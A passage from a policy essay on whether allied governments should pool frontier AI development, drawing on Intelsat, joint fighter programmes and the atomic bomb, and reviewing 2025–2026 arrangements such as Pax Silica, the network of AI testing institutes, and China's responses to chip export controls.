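Pooling went much better in satellite communications. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts the history behind MacAskill's proposal. In the early 1960s the United States was behind in human spaceflight but well ahead in communications satellites, and it could have built a global network alone. It chose to share one, mainly to win friends in developing countries and gain an easy victory over the Soviet Union. It also wanted to stop AT&T, the American telephone company, from building a private monopoly that served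 only rich countries.

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat. Members put in capital and paid for the satellite service they used, and they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and bought the satellites from competing suppliers.

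The voting rules gave the United States control, with limits. It started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

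The allies avoided building duplicate satellite systems for a while. Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and allowed members to set up separate regional systems, which several had done by the 1980s.

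The Soviet Union founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, and Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Moscow might not have bothered with an international organisation if the Americans hadn't created one. It would have built the satellites anyway, since it needed them to reach its remote regions and had launched its first communications satellite in 1965.

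Pooling therefore seems not to have intensified this race, and it may have helped the allies win it. But losing mattered little. Armed forces on both sides had separate communications, and coming second in international television did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack. In the terms of the race models, enmity was low. Intelsat's technology also wasn't dangerous, so we can't learn from its history whether a pool with a comfortable lead would use that lead to improve safety.

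Forethought points out that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, which could give those allies more bargaining power. They may also have less reason to accept an American majority if, unlike the Europeans of 1964, they believe they could build something of their own.

### Joint fighter aircraft

Fighter jets are the best-known examples of allies sharing a single development programme, and they are often late. Belfield uses one of them, the F-35, as a model. The US Marine Corps planned to have its first F-35s ready for combat in about 2010, but they were not ready until 2015.

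An old rule of thumb in defence economics holds that the total cost of development rises in proportion to the square root of the number of partners, and the time it takes in proportion to the cube root. With four equal partners, a programme costs twice as much in total as a national one, so each country pays half of what it would pay alone, but development takes about 60 per cent longer. The evidence for the exact formula is weak, but partners are known to add cost and delay because each wants the aircraft to do something different and each wants factories at home.

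Applied to AI, the rule would turn a 24-month project into one of about 38 months. That delay would be worth accepting for an ally that couldn't otherwise afford a frontier model, but terrible for a leader three months ahead of its rival. The delay might be much shorter for AI, because partners wouldn't have to divide up the manufacture of wings and engines, but arguments over where to put the data centres could slow the project in a similar way.

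The Eurofighter Typhoon is a rough comparison. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain developed it together and set up a final assembly line in each country. France left the project in 1985, partly because it wanted an aircraft that could fly from its carriers, and built the Rafale alone. Both aircraft entered service in the early 2000s. The joint programme ended some duplication among its four members, but because France left, Europe still paid for two similar fighters. France got the aircraft it wanted by working alone, but not much sooner than its neighbours got theirs, though budget cuts after the Cold War delayed both programmes.

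RAND's study *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (2013) found that costs grew faster in programmes shared between American armed services, such as the Air Force and the Navy, than in single-service programmes, by enough to wipe out the expected savings. It shows that people who need different aircraft shouldn't necessarily share one. The study is sometimes used as evidence against international projects, but it didn't directly examine what happens when several governments share the costs.

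The F-35 partners accepted common rules, particularly on exports and secrecy. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft. Turkey has since flown its own fighter, the Kaan. It had planned one before the dispute, but losing the F-35 gave it another reason to finish, much as the McMahon Act gave Britain another reason to build its own atomic bomb.

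China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011. China developed it while the leading American stealth fighter was the F-22, which the United States built alone and refused to export. So China would very probably have built the J-20 even if the F-35 had had no foreign partners.

Sharing the F-35 with allies gave thieves more places to steal from. In 2016 a hacker took data on the aircraft from a small Australian contractor. But American companies lost military secrets too. The same year, a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty in the United States to helping hackers steal information about American military aircraft.

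### What the cases have in common

These are judgements about probabilities, especially in the last column.

| Project | Did allied duplication fall? | Common rules | Would the rival have done much the same against the United States alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes, until 1946 | Mutual consent and secrecy, until 1948 | Yes, perhaps a little later |
| Multilateral Force | No | A global treaty, once NATO had dropped the fleet | No |
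| SDI | Hardly at all | Only on secrecy, costs and ownership | Yes |
| Intelsat | Yes, for about a decade | Weighted votes and a single network | Mostly, though perhaps without Intersputnik |
| Joint fighters | Partly | Exports and secrecy | Yes |

Allies stopped duplicating one another's work when they had no realistic alternative to a joint project, and often resumed when they gained one. The Europeans, for example, stayed in Intelsat while they couldn't build satellites and set up regional systems once they could. This suggests that a joint AI project would hold together best with allies far from the frontier, but those allies also have the least duplication to end. Most of the duplication in frontier AI today is between American companies, and none of the five projects merged competing companies like these.

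Rivals paid more attention to what the leader could do than to how many partners it had. The exception was the Multilateral Force, where their concern was one particular member. By analogy, China may care more about whether an AI alliance includes Taiwan or Japan than about whether it has five members or fifteen. If so, MacAskill's decision to leave Taiwan out of the founding group makes sense.

The atomic bomb is the only one of the five projects that gave an alliance a long lead in something extremely dangerous. The United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did, sixteen times as long as the present gap in AI. The Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage over Moscow. Holloway says the two governments did not discuss the substance of the problem until talks on international control opened at the United Nations in June 1946. The talks failed, even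 though the long lead had given the allies time to reach an agreement. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans told him, but that an honest conversation before Hiroshima might have left less bitterness.

We can't infer from five famous projects how often pooling provokes a rival. The United States led or proposed all of them except the Typhoon, and most date from the Cold War, when Moscow and Washington would have competed over almost anything. A rival less committed to competing might have been easier to provoke, because it would have had more room to increase its effort.

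### How AI differs

Theft would hurt an AI alliance more than it hurt the allies in the 1940s. Beria had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, but the Soviet Union needed almost four more years to find the uranium, build the reactors and produce the plutonium. Anyone with suitable chips can run a stolen AI model, so one spy like Klaus Fuchs could wipe out a lead that took an alliance years to build.

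Withholding supplies may work better now than it did then. Geologists can find uranium in many kinds of rock if someone funds the search, and the Soviet Union had enough within a few years. Making advanced chips requires lithography machines, which a rival that can't buy them would have to build. Export controls on chips could therefore delay a rival for longer than Groves's attempt to corner the uranium market did, even if they give it just as strong a reason to find its own supply.

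Nuclear tests were also easier to detect than AI training runs are. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. A training run leaves no fallout, so two AI alliances could each believe for months that the other was ahead, which makes a mistake like the one about Germany more likely.

Governments owned the bomb and paid for the fighters, while private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them. A government that wanted to pool those models would have to buy out, persuade or compel its own companies before it could offer allies much, and the companies would keep competing while it tried.

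The largest difference between earlier allied projects and an AI alliance may be how much time they had. Intelsat was a friendly project with a dominant leader and no serious opposition, yet its founders took two years to agree on provisional terms and four more, from 1969 to 1973, to replace them with permanent ones. If an AI alliance took as long, the best models at the start of the negotiations would be long out of date by the end, and the rival would have had those years to prepare.

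## Allied AI arrangements in 2025 and 2026

No group of allied governments is building a frontier model together. The planned European laboratory comes closest, but it hasn't started work. Since the start of 2025, allies have mostly pooled supply chains, investment plans, tests of existing models and a few supercomputers. Governments reached several of these agreements much faster than they reached Intelsat's, partly because the new agreements require them to give up so little.

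### Pax Silica

The arrangement with the most members is Pax Silica, which the US State Department leads. Its purpose is to secure everything AI depends on, from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD sent guests to the launch, as NE Global reported in *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

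The members contribute different resources. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* lists memory chips from South Korea, chemicals from Japan, minerals from Australia and the Nordic countries, chip design from Israel, and energy and capital from the Gulf. Taiwan, the hardest supplier to replace, takes part indirectly, having endorsed the declaration's principles through a separate diplomatic arrangement.

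Companies were trading most of these things before their governments signed anything, and extra supply helps only where supply is short. Suppose the allies have enough factory capacity for 100 chips a month, enough memory for 110 and enough minerals for 150. A new mine wouldn't increase output. But if China cut off its minerals and left the allies with enough for only 60, the same mine could keep output at 100. Pax Silica's mineral projects therefore seem more likely to protect the alliance's lead than to extend it. That protection may be worth having, since China has already used its control of critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs.

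Pax Silica is non-binding. In the copy of the declaration that the Lithuanian government published, the signatories mostly state beliefs and aims, such as support for a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics also call it unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

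In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. That sum is less than 0.1 per cent of the AI investment that American technology companies announced in a single year. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

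Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, wants "tangible projects". In an interview for *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (IANS, 2026), he named three, none of which involves training a model: a $50 million AI logistics system for Panama, a course in advanced manufacturing developed with Stanford University, and an industrial zone in the Philippines.

The Panama project shows that these arrangements are still at an early stage. Helberg described it in June, but in August the State Department was still inviting applications for what seems to be the same system. It would verify shipping records cryptographically, use AI to pick out risky cargo and let the rest through faster. The system might help catch smuggled chips. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

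In the Philippines the obstacle is local opposition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a planned manufacturing and data hub the size of 3,000 football fields, which the government estimates could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against it, and activists say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The United States faces the same problem, and in October San Francisco and Oakland temporarily banned new data centres. Governments that pool their land and electricity still need their voters' consent, and disputes like these could use up some of the months that pooling is supposed to save.

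### A common policy of growth

The State Department held a second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Ten countries joined Pax Silica that week, and 35 governments, including some that had not joined, signed a separate text on AI policy. Japan's foreign ministry published it as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*.

The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" with rules that encourage innovation and investment. They plan joint research on energy, critical minerals, workforce skills and chips. They will "explore" exporting their AI technology together, and want to help private companies invest across borders in data centres, computing power, and open and closed models.

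The governments mostly use noncommittal verbs such as "seek", "endeavor" and "aspire". They specify no deadlines, sums of money or penalties. They also don't promise one another access to any particular model or a set amount of compute, which a country without a frontier developer might want most.

The word "safety" does not appear in the statement. The signatories want AI to be "secure and trusted", but they don't agree to test models before release or decide what level of risk would be too high. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the text as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That is a little stronger than the wording, which doesn't rule out strict rules, but it is a fair description of what the organisers wanted. Helberg told IANS it was "incredibly important" for people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology".

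The US government had taken a similar position in February at an AI summit in India. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted American technology as a way for allies to gain "real AI sovereignty".

An agreement like this could make the internal race slightly worse. If a member government wanted to require three months of testing, its companies could already complain that competitors in allied countries faced no such rule. The June statement gives them another argument. The effect is probably small, since the statement isn't binding and the leading developers are all American.

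### Choosing between Washington and Beijing

In August 2026 Reuters reviewed a draft State Department letter to all 35 signatories of the June statement (*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, published by The Jerusalem Post). The draft warned that they could not belong to Pax Silica and also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. The draft did not name China, but a US official confirmed that the target was Beijing's rival framework, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

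Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica (on 25 June) and WAICO (on 16 July). It has large reserves of critical minerals, and the State Department had celebrated it as Pax Silica's first Central Asian member.

It isn't clear whether Washington ever sent the letter. Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send it or whether officials would change it first, and the department declined to comment. On 10 September, The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand, in *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). Two months later, The Astana Times ran an opinion article by Kemelova, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), whose headline still referred to both partnerships. American diplomats may have dropped the idea or raised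 it privately, but Kazakhstan does not seem to have had to choose between the two.

Kazakhstan still didn't choose a side after the press reported on the draft. Four days after the first report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). The two countries were also working together on AI for managing water. President Tokayev later told China's state news agency that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that Beijing shared this view.

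Money may explain some of this. During Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. That is sixty times the planned Pax Silica fund, which all the members would have to share. The comparison overstates China's offer, because the $15 billion covers much besides AI and companies often announce deals they never complete. Still, a country in Kazakhstan's position would need a much better American offer before it gave up the Chinese one.

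An ultimatum works best on partners with little to lose by accepting it. Japan gains almost nothing from staying out of Pax Silica to please Beijing, so it would choose Washington even without an ultimatum. Given an ultimatum, Kazakhstan might choose Beijing, and the United States would then lose the minerals that were its reason for inviting Kazakhstan.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, points out that the letter was an attempt to make up for Pax Silica being non-binding. Countries join a loose framework quickly because it requires little of them, and for the same reason they can join a second one. Making Pax Silica exclusive would make it more like an alliance, with fewer members.

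Exclusivity would also change how Pax Silica affects the race with China. Helping allies secure their own minerals doesn't directly slow China down. But Reuters reports that officials hoped to starve China of resources by making countries pick sides, and that they wanted Pax Silica to lead its members towards export controls. Chinese leaders would find it harder to see an exclusive Pax Silica as purely defensive.

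By November the United States was seeking a further commitment from a smaller group. On the 15th, at a retreat that Helberg organised, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were all seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days. The Netherlands matters most of the three because it is home to ASML, which makes lithography machines.

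The ten governments intend to protect sensitive technologies, including software, components and manufacturing know-how, that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. They also intend to protect ports, energy systems, communications and other infrastructure. They plan to coordinate against economic coercion and rely less on vulnerable suppliers. Like the draft letter, the declaration doesn't name China. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week.

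This could help the alliance keep its lead by making theft harder. But the governments have not settled how they will carry out their promises. They have proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Judging by their names, none would decide whether a new model is safe to release.

### Testing models together

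Countries cooperate on AI safety mainly through national AI institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names.

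The new name fits the network's work. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a later exercise covering ten languages, models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025, members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, for problems such as leaking private information.

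These exercises address how to measure danger. A common safety standard would also require agreement on how much danger is acceptable, which the network has not reached. Suppose the British and Japanese institutes agree that a model completes 40 per cent of a set of cyberattack tasks, but Britain would tolerate 50 per cent and Japan only 30. A developer could release the model in Britain first, and Japan would then face pressure to allow it too.

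Common measurements are still useful. If the British test had given 25 per cent and the Japanese test 55 per cent, the two governments might have spent months arguing about which was right before they could discuss a limit.

Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely than the network as a whole. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 both worked with OpenAI on the security of its ChatGPT agent, and the American institute found weaknesses that the company then fixed. In 2026 they ran the joint test of China's Kimi K3. The companies gave them access to the American models voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to block a release. Such testing makes a model safer if the developer acts on the results, but it doesn't stop a competitor from releasing first.

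The European Union has come closest to a binding common standard. Its AI Act applies in all 27 member countries and, since August 2025, has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. American companies must comply to sell those models in Europe. However, under the voluntary code that explains how to comply, developers largely define for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, so competitors with the same duties can set different limits.

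The internal race is mostly between American companies, so a European rule can affect it only if those companies would rather comply than leave the European market. A company might also release a model in the United States first and bring it to Europe later. European customers would then have less access to models, though those models would be released more cautiously, and the race between the companies would continue much as before.

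Every member of the network still runs its own institute and does the joint testing in addition to its national work. Joint testing does reduce some duplication, because one institute can write a test that the others translate and reuse. Most joint tests are unlikely to alarm a rival, but tests of a model's cyberattack skills are more sensitive because they would also help a developer improve those skills.

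### Military AI and bilateral deals

AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers other military technology, including AI. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries flew drones together and used AI to look for military targets on the ground. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during the flights. They have also worked on shared algorithms that help patrol aircraft detect submarines from underwater sound.

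AUKUS does pool AI models, but they are small, specialised and far from frontier AI. It also has some legal backing. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from export licences, so engineers can share some designs without waiting months for permission. The three countries still run their own military AI programmes alongside the joint work. A shared target-recognition system has to work reliably on all three countries' equipment, but that standard has little bearing on when a company should release a general-purpose model.

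The United States signed bilateral technology deals with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea that October. The British deal, a memorandum of understanding that neither side can enforce, covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It includes plans for joint research and investment, and for closer cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes, with work on measurement and standards and exchanges of staff.

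Putting safety work into a wider deal exposes it to unrelated disputes. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the British deal over trade disagreements. The institutes' partnership evidently survived, since they tested Kimi K3 together in 2026. It was older than the deal and rested on a working relationship between staff, which may make it more durable than the promises governments announce at summits.

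The United States has also agreed to put American-designed AI infrastructure in partner countries. In May 2025 it and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. American companies are to use much of it. The Emirates get chips they couldn't otherwise buy in exchange for land, energy and capital, which American developers find increasingly hard to get at home.

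This adds to the compute available to the American side. It doesn't end any duplication, because the companies that rent the data centres still compete with one another and the Emirates continue to develop their own models. It also adds compute without first reducing the number of competitors, which appears to be the wrong order under Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

### Shared compute in Europe

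European governments have pooled money for supercomputers for years through a joint body with its own budget under EU law. The body's most powerful machine so far is Jupiter, in Germany. It cost about €500 million; the EU paid half, and the German federal and state governments paid the rest. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* reports that Jupiter has 24,000 AI chips. A second large machine, Alice Recoque in France, was due to arrive in 2026. The EU has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, though Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute.

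By a rough estimate, this is far from a frontier project. If each of Jupiter's chips performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the whole machine could perform about 7.5 × 10^25 in three months, a little under four times the computation used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. Jupiter would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, the threshold at which MacAskill's draft treaty would require approval. Nobody would get the whole machine for that long, because climate scientists, biologists and many other researchers also use it.

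Other projects pool compute across more borders. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories from the United States and other countries around the world to build large models for science and engineering. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning. If these projects succeed, a joint frontier project would be easier to set up, but neither group is running one.

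Shared supercomputers such as Jupiter replace some national spending, since a government that pays part of the cost has less need to buy its own. The planned European laboratory would add a developer, because France's Mistral already trains large models and would not have to stop when the laboratory opens.

### Dependence on American models

Most allies will use American models even if they also build their own, and they disagree about how dangerous that is. The organisers of Pax Silica favour the view that deep integration protects everyone. If American developers need Dutch machines and Korean memory, Washington has a reason not to cut off the Netherlands or South Korea. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune describes this as giving each country a stake in the others' success.

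The opposite view is that integration mostly means dependence on foreign suppliers. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* points out that a foreign supplier can restrict or withdraw access at any time, and that foreign law determines how well the supplier protects a customer's data.

The United States and its allies could hurt each other, but not equally fast. If an American company or the US government cut off a model that an ally's hospitals and banks relied on, the ally would be affected the same day. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had, and American developers would keep using the chips they had already bought. The shortage might take a year or more to affect them. The United States would therefore have the advantage in a dispute lasting a few weeks, even if a long one would hurt it more.

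This dependence, like their reliance on American military protection, makes allies less likely to insist on more testing, especially if each suspects that a more compliant ally would get the newest model first.

An ally that worries about being cut off may start building an alternative. Suppose losing access would cost it 100, and maintaining a weaker model of its own would cost 8 a year. If it puts the chance of losing access at 5 per cent a year, its expected annual loss is 5 and its own model isn't worth the money. If a public threat raises its estimate to 10 per cent, its expected loss becomes 10 and the model is worth paying for. Threats meant to hold a coalition together can therefore bring back the duplication that pooling is supposed to end. The McMahon Act had a similar effect when it ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

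Chinese open models give poorer countries a cheaper way to insure against losing access to AI, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it without the developer's permission. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said in August that his country wanted both America's advanced chips and models and China's much cheaper open models. Uzbekistan has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. American officials who want countries like Uzbekistan to choose between America and China would do better to offer them guaranteed access at an affordable price, which the June statement does not do.

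### Growth and safety commitments compared

| Arrangement | What the partners pool | What binds them | Effect on national efforts | Common safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, including its June and November texts | Supply chains and investment plans | Political promises | Adds to them | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Tests and methods | Political promises | Adds joint tests, saves a little duplication | Shared methods, no pass mark |
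| EU AI Act | Rules for developers | EU law | Replaces separate national rules | Common duties, no common risk limit |
| AUKUS work on AI | Military models and trials | Partly law, through export exemptions | Adds to them | None for frontier AI |
| US deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea | Research and investment plans | Political promises | Adds to them | None |
| EU supercomputers | Machines and their cost | EU law and funding agreements | Replaces some national spending | None |
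| Planned European laboratory | Over €1 billion in initial funding | Not yet running | Would add a developer | None yet |

More governments have joined commitments on AI growth than on AI safety. The June statement has 35 signatories, while the network of safety institutes began with ten members. The growth commitments also involve larger sums and physical projects, though many are still plans. The institutes, however, have finished several joint tests and published results, while Pax Silica has not shown comparable progress on its fund or its system in Panama. The strictest commitments of either kind are in EU law, to which the United States is not a party.

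None of these arrangements has merged two frontier developers or set a common limit on how fast they may develop AI, so allied developers still race each other much as they would have otherwise. At most, the arrangements have helped the allies' lead by securing supplies and adding compute, and no government has promised to use any of the extra time that lead provides for safety work.

Six of Pax Silica's seven founders, all except Israel, also helped to found the network of institutes, so the gap between growth and safety can't be explained by different governments being in charge of each. These six could connect the two efforts, for example by reserving space in jointly funded data centres for developers whose models pass a joint test. That would require a pass mark, which they have not yet agreed on.

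## How China has responded, and whether the lead has bought caution

Control over chipmaking is the one thing allied governments have pooled specifically to slow China down. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. In early 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make similar machines, agreed to join in. That July Japan began requiring licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands restricted exports of more of ASML's lithography machines. The company already couldn't sell its best ones to China.

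China's behaviour since then is the best evidence on the last step of the optimistic argument, that the rival's response doesn't cancel the alliance's lead. But China may have had several reasons for what it did. It may have been reacting to the loss of chips, which would have hurt just as much if one country had controlled the whole supply. It may also have been reacting to allies joining forces, or carrying out plans it already had. The reasons in this table are judgements based mostly on timing.

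| What China did | When | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a state chip fund | 2014 | Older industrial policy |
| Adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | 2017 | Older industrial policy |
| Began a national programme of data centres in its western regions | 2022 | Older industrial policy |
| Required licences to export gallium and germanium | 2023 | Loss of chips and machines |
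| Enlarged the chip fund | 2024 | Older policy and loss of chips |
| Banned some mineral exports to the United States | 2024 | Loss of chips and machines |
| Founded its own AI safety association | 2025 | Perhaps its exclusion from an allied group |
| Proposed, then launched, its own international AI organisation | 2025 and 2026 | Partly allied groups |

### Minerals, money and home-made chips

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used by chipmakers, would need licences. The ministry cited national security and named no country. The licensing requirement looks like a response to the allies, but China's later measures responded to actions the United States had taken alone. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend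 on. A day later, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

In October 2025, soon after Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing Chinese rare earths, with closer checks on anything meant for advanced chips. Beijing suspended both measures in November, after Trump and Xi met. China retaliated whether or not the allies were involved, so it was probably responding to the restrictions themselves. The allies mattered because, without their cooperation, some restricted technology would still have reached China.

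Economists have found signs of that leak. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't cover, and lost about $130 billion in stock market value. On the bank's blog, the researchers pointed to evidence that China had responded by innovating more at home and buying more from non-American companies that sell similar technology. Allied controls block those purchases, which leaves innovation at home. The study doesn't estimate the added effect of Japanese and Dutch controls or measure progress in AI.

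State funding for chips was rising long before the controls. China's national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and 204 billion in its second in 2019, a 47 per cent increase. Another increase of that size would have brought the third round to about 300 billion. That round raised 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024, so by this rough estimate the controls explain about an eighth of that total. The true share could be much larger, because Beijing might have cut funding without the controls, and because Washington had already begun restricting Huawei before the second round.

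China also began designing AI chips before the allies acted. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates the work to years before the current AI boom, and reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train them. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can train on domestic chips, but it costs them more.

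So the controls gave Chinese developers a reason to buy chips they would otherwise have avoided. That helps Huawei, but the company still can't make many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at a little over 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

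The gap halves, but Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The analysis that Anthropic cites gives a figure several times higher, 4 per cent in 2026, so these estimates are rough. On either estimate, China has not come close to replacing what the allies withhold.

Washington could undo much of this by selling chips to China. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain computing power that its own factories could not match in a year until at least 2028. Japan and the Netherlands would then have given up sales of chipmaking machines to slow China while an American company sold it finished chips. Allies who expect that have less reason to keep their own controls.

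### The reply to allied groups

China's data-centre programme, East Data West Compute, aims to move computing work from the crowded east to regions with more land and electricity. It began months before the first American chip controls, so neither the controls nor the allies' support for them can have caused it. According to Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, the programme was a year old in 2023, when China already had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres.

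China's clearest official response to pooling itself is its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In it, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It separately opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and coercion. Two years before Pax Silica existed, then, Beijing was already objecting to allied groups as well as to the loss of chips, though both objections leave room for groups that don't exclude China.

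The founders of the international network of AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out in November 2024. Three months later, Chinese researchers and policy advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support, and published a framework that proposed international cooperation against serious AI risks. If this was a reaction to being left out, it was a very mild one. China may have wanted a body like this anyway, since many countries were creating them.

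WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation that Washington wanted its partners to avoid, is a more ambitious rival. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with an action plan calling for common technical standards and for AI to be safe and controllable. Xi Jinping launched it a year later (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). The proposal came five months before the first Pax Silica declaration, so Pax Silica can't have prompted it, although earlier allied groups may have. Kazakhstan joined WAICO three weeks after joining Pax Silica, which suggests that Beijing doesn't require WAICO members to choose between the two.

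China's visible reaction to pooling itself has been diplomatic, as the Warsaw Pact's was to NATO's planned nuclear fleet. WAICO competes for members and for influence over standards, neither of which involves training models. China's reaction to losing access to chips has been more expensive and affects the race directly. An allied project to build a frontier model could provoke a different reaction, but nobody has tried one.

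### Whether Beijing is racing at all

Pooling can only make a rival speed up if the rival is pursuing the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and China's leaders had not made it a national target. The leaders wanted factories, hospitals and offices to use AI so that the economy could depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large state project to build AGI, and concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies.

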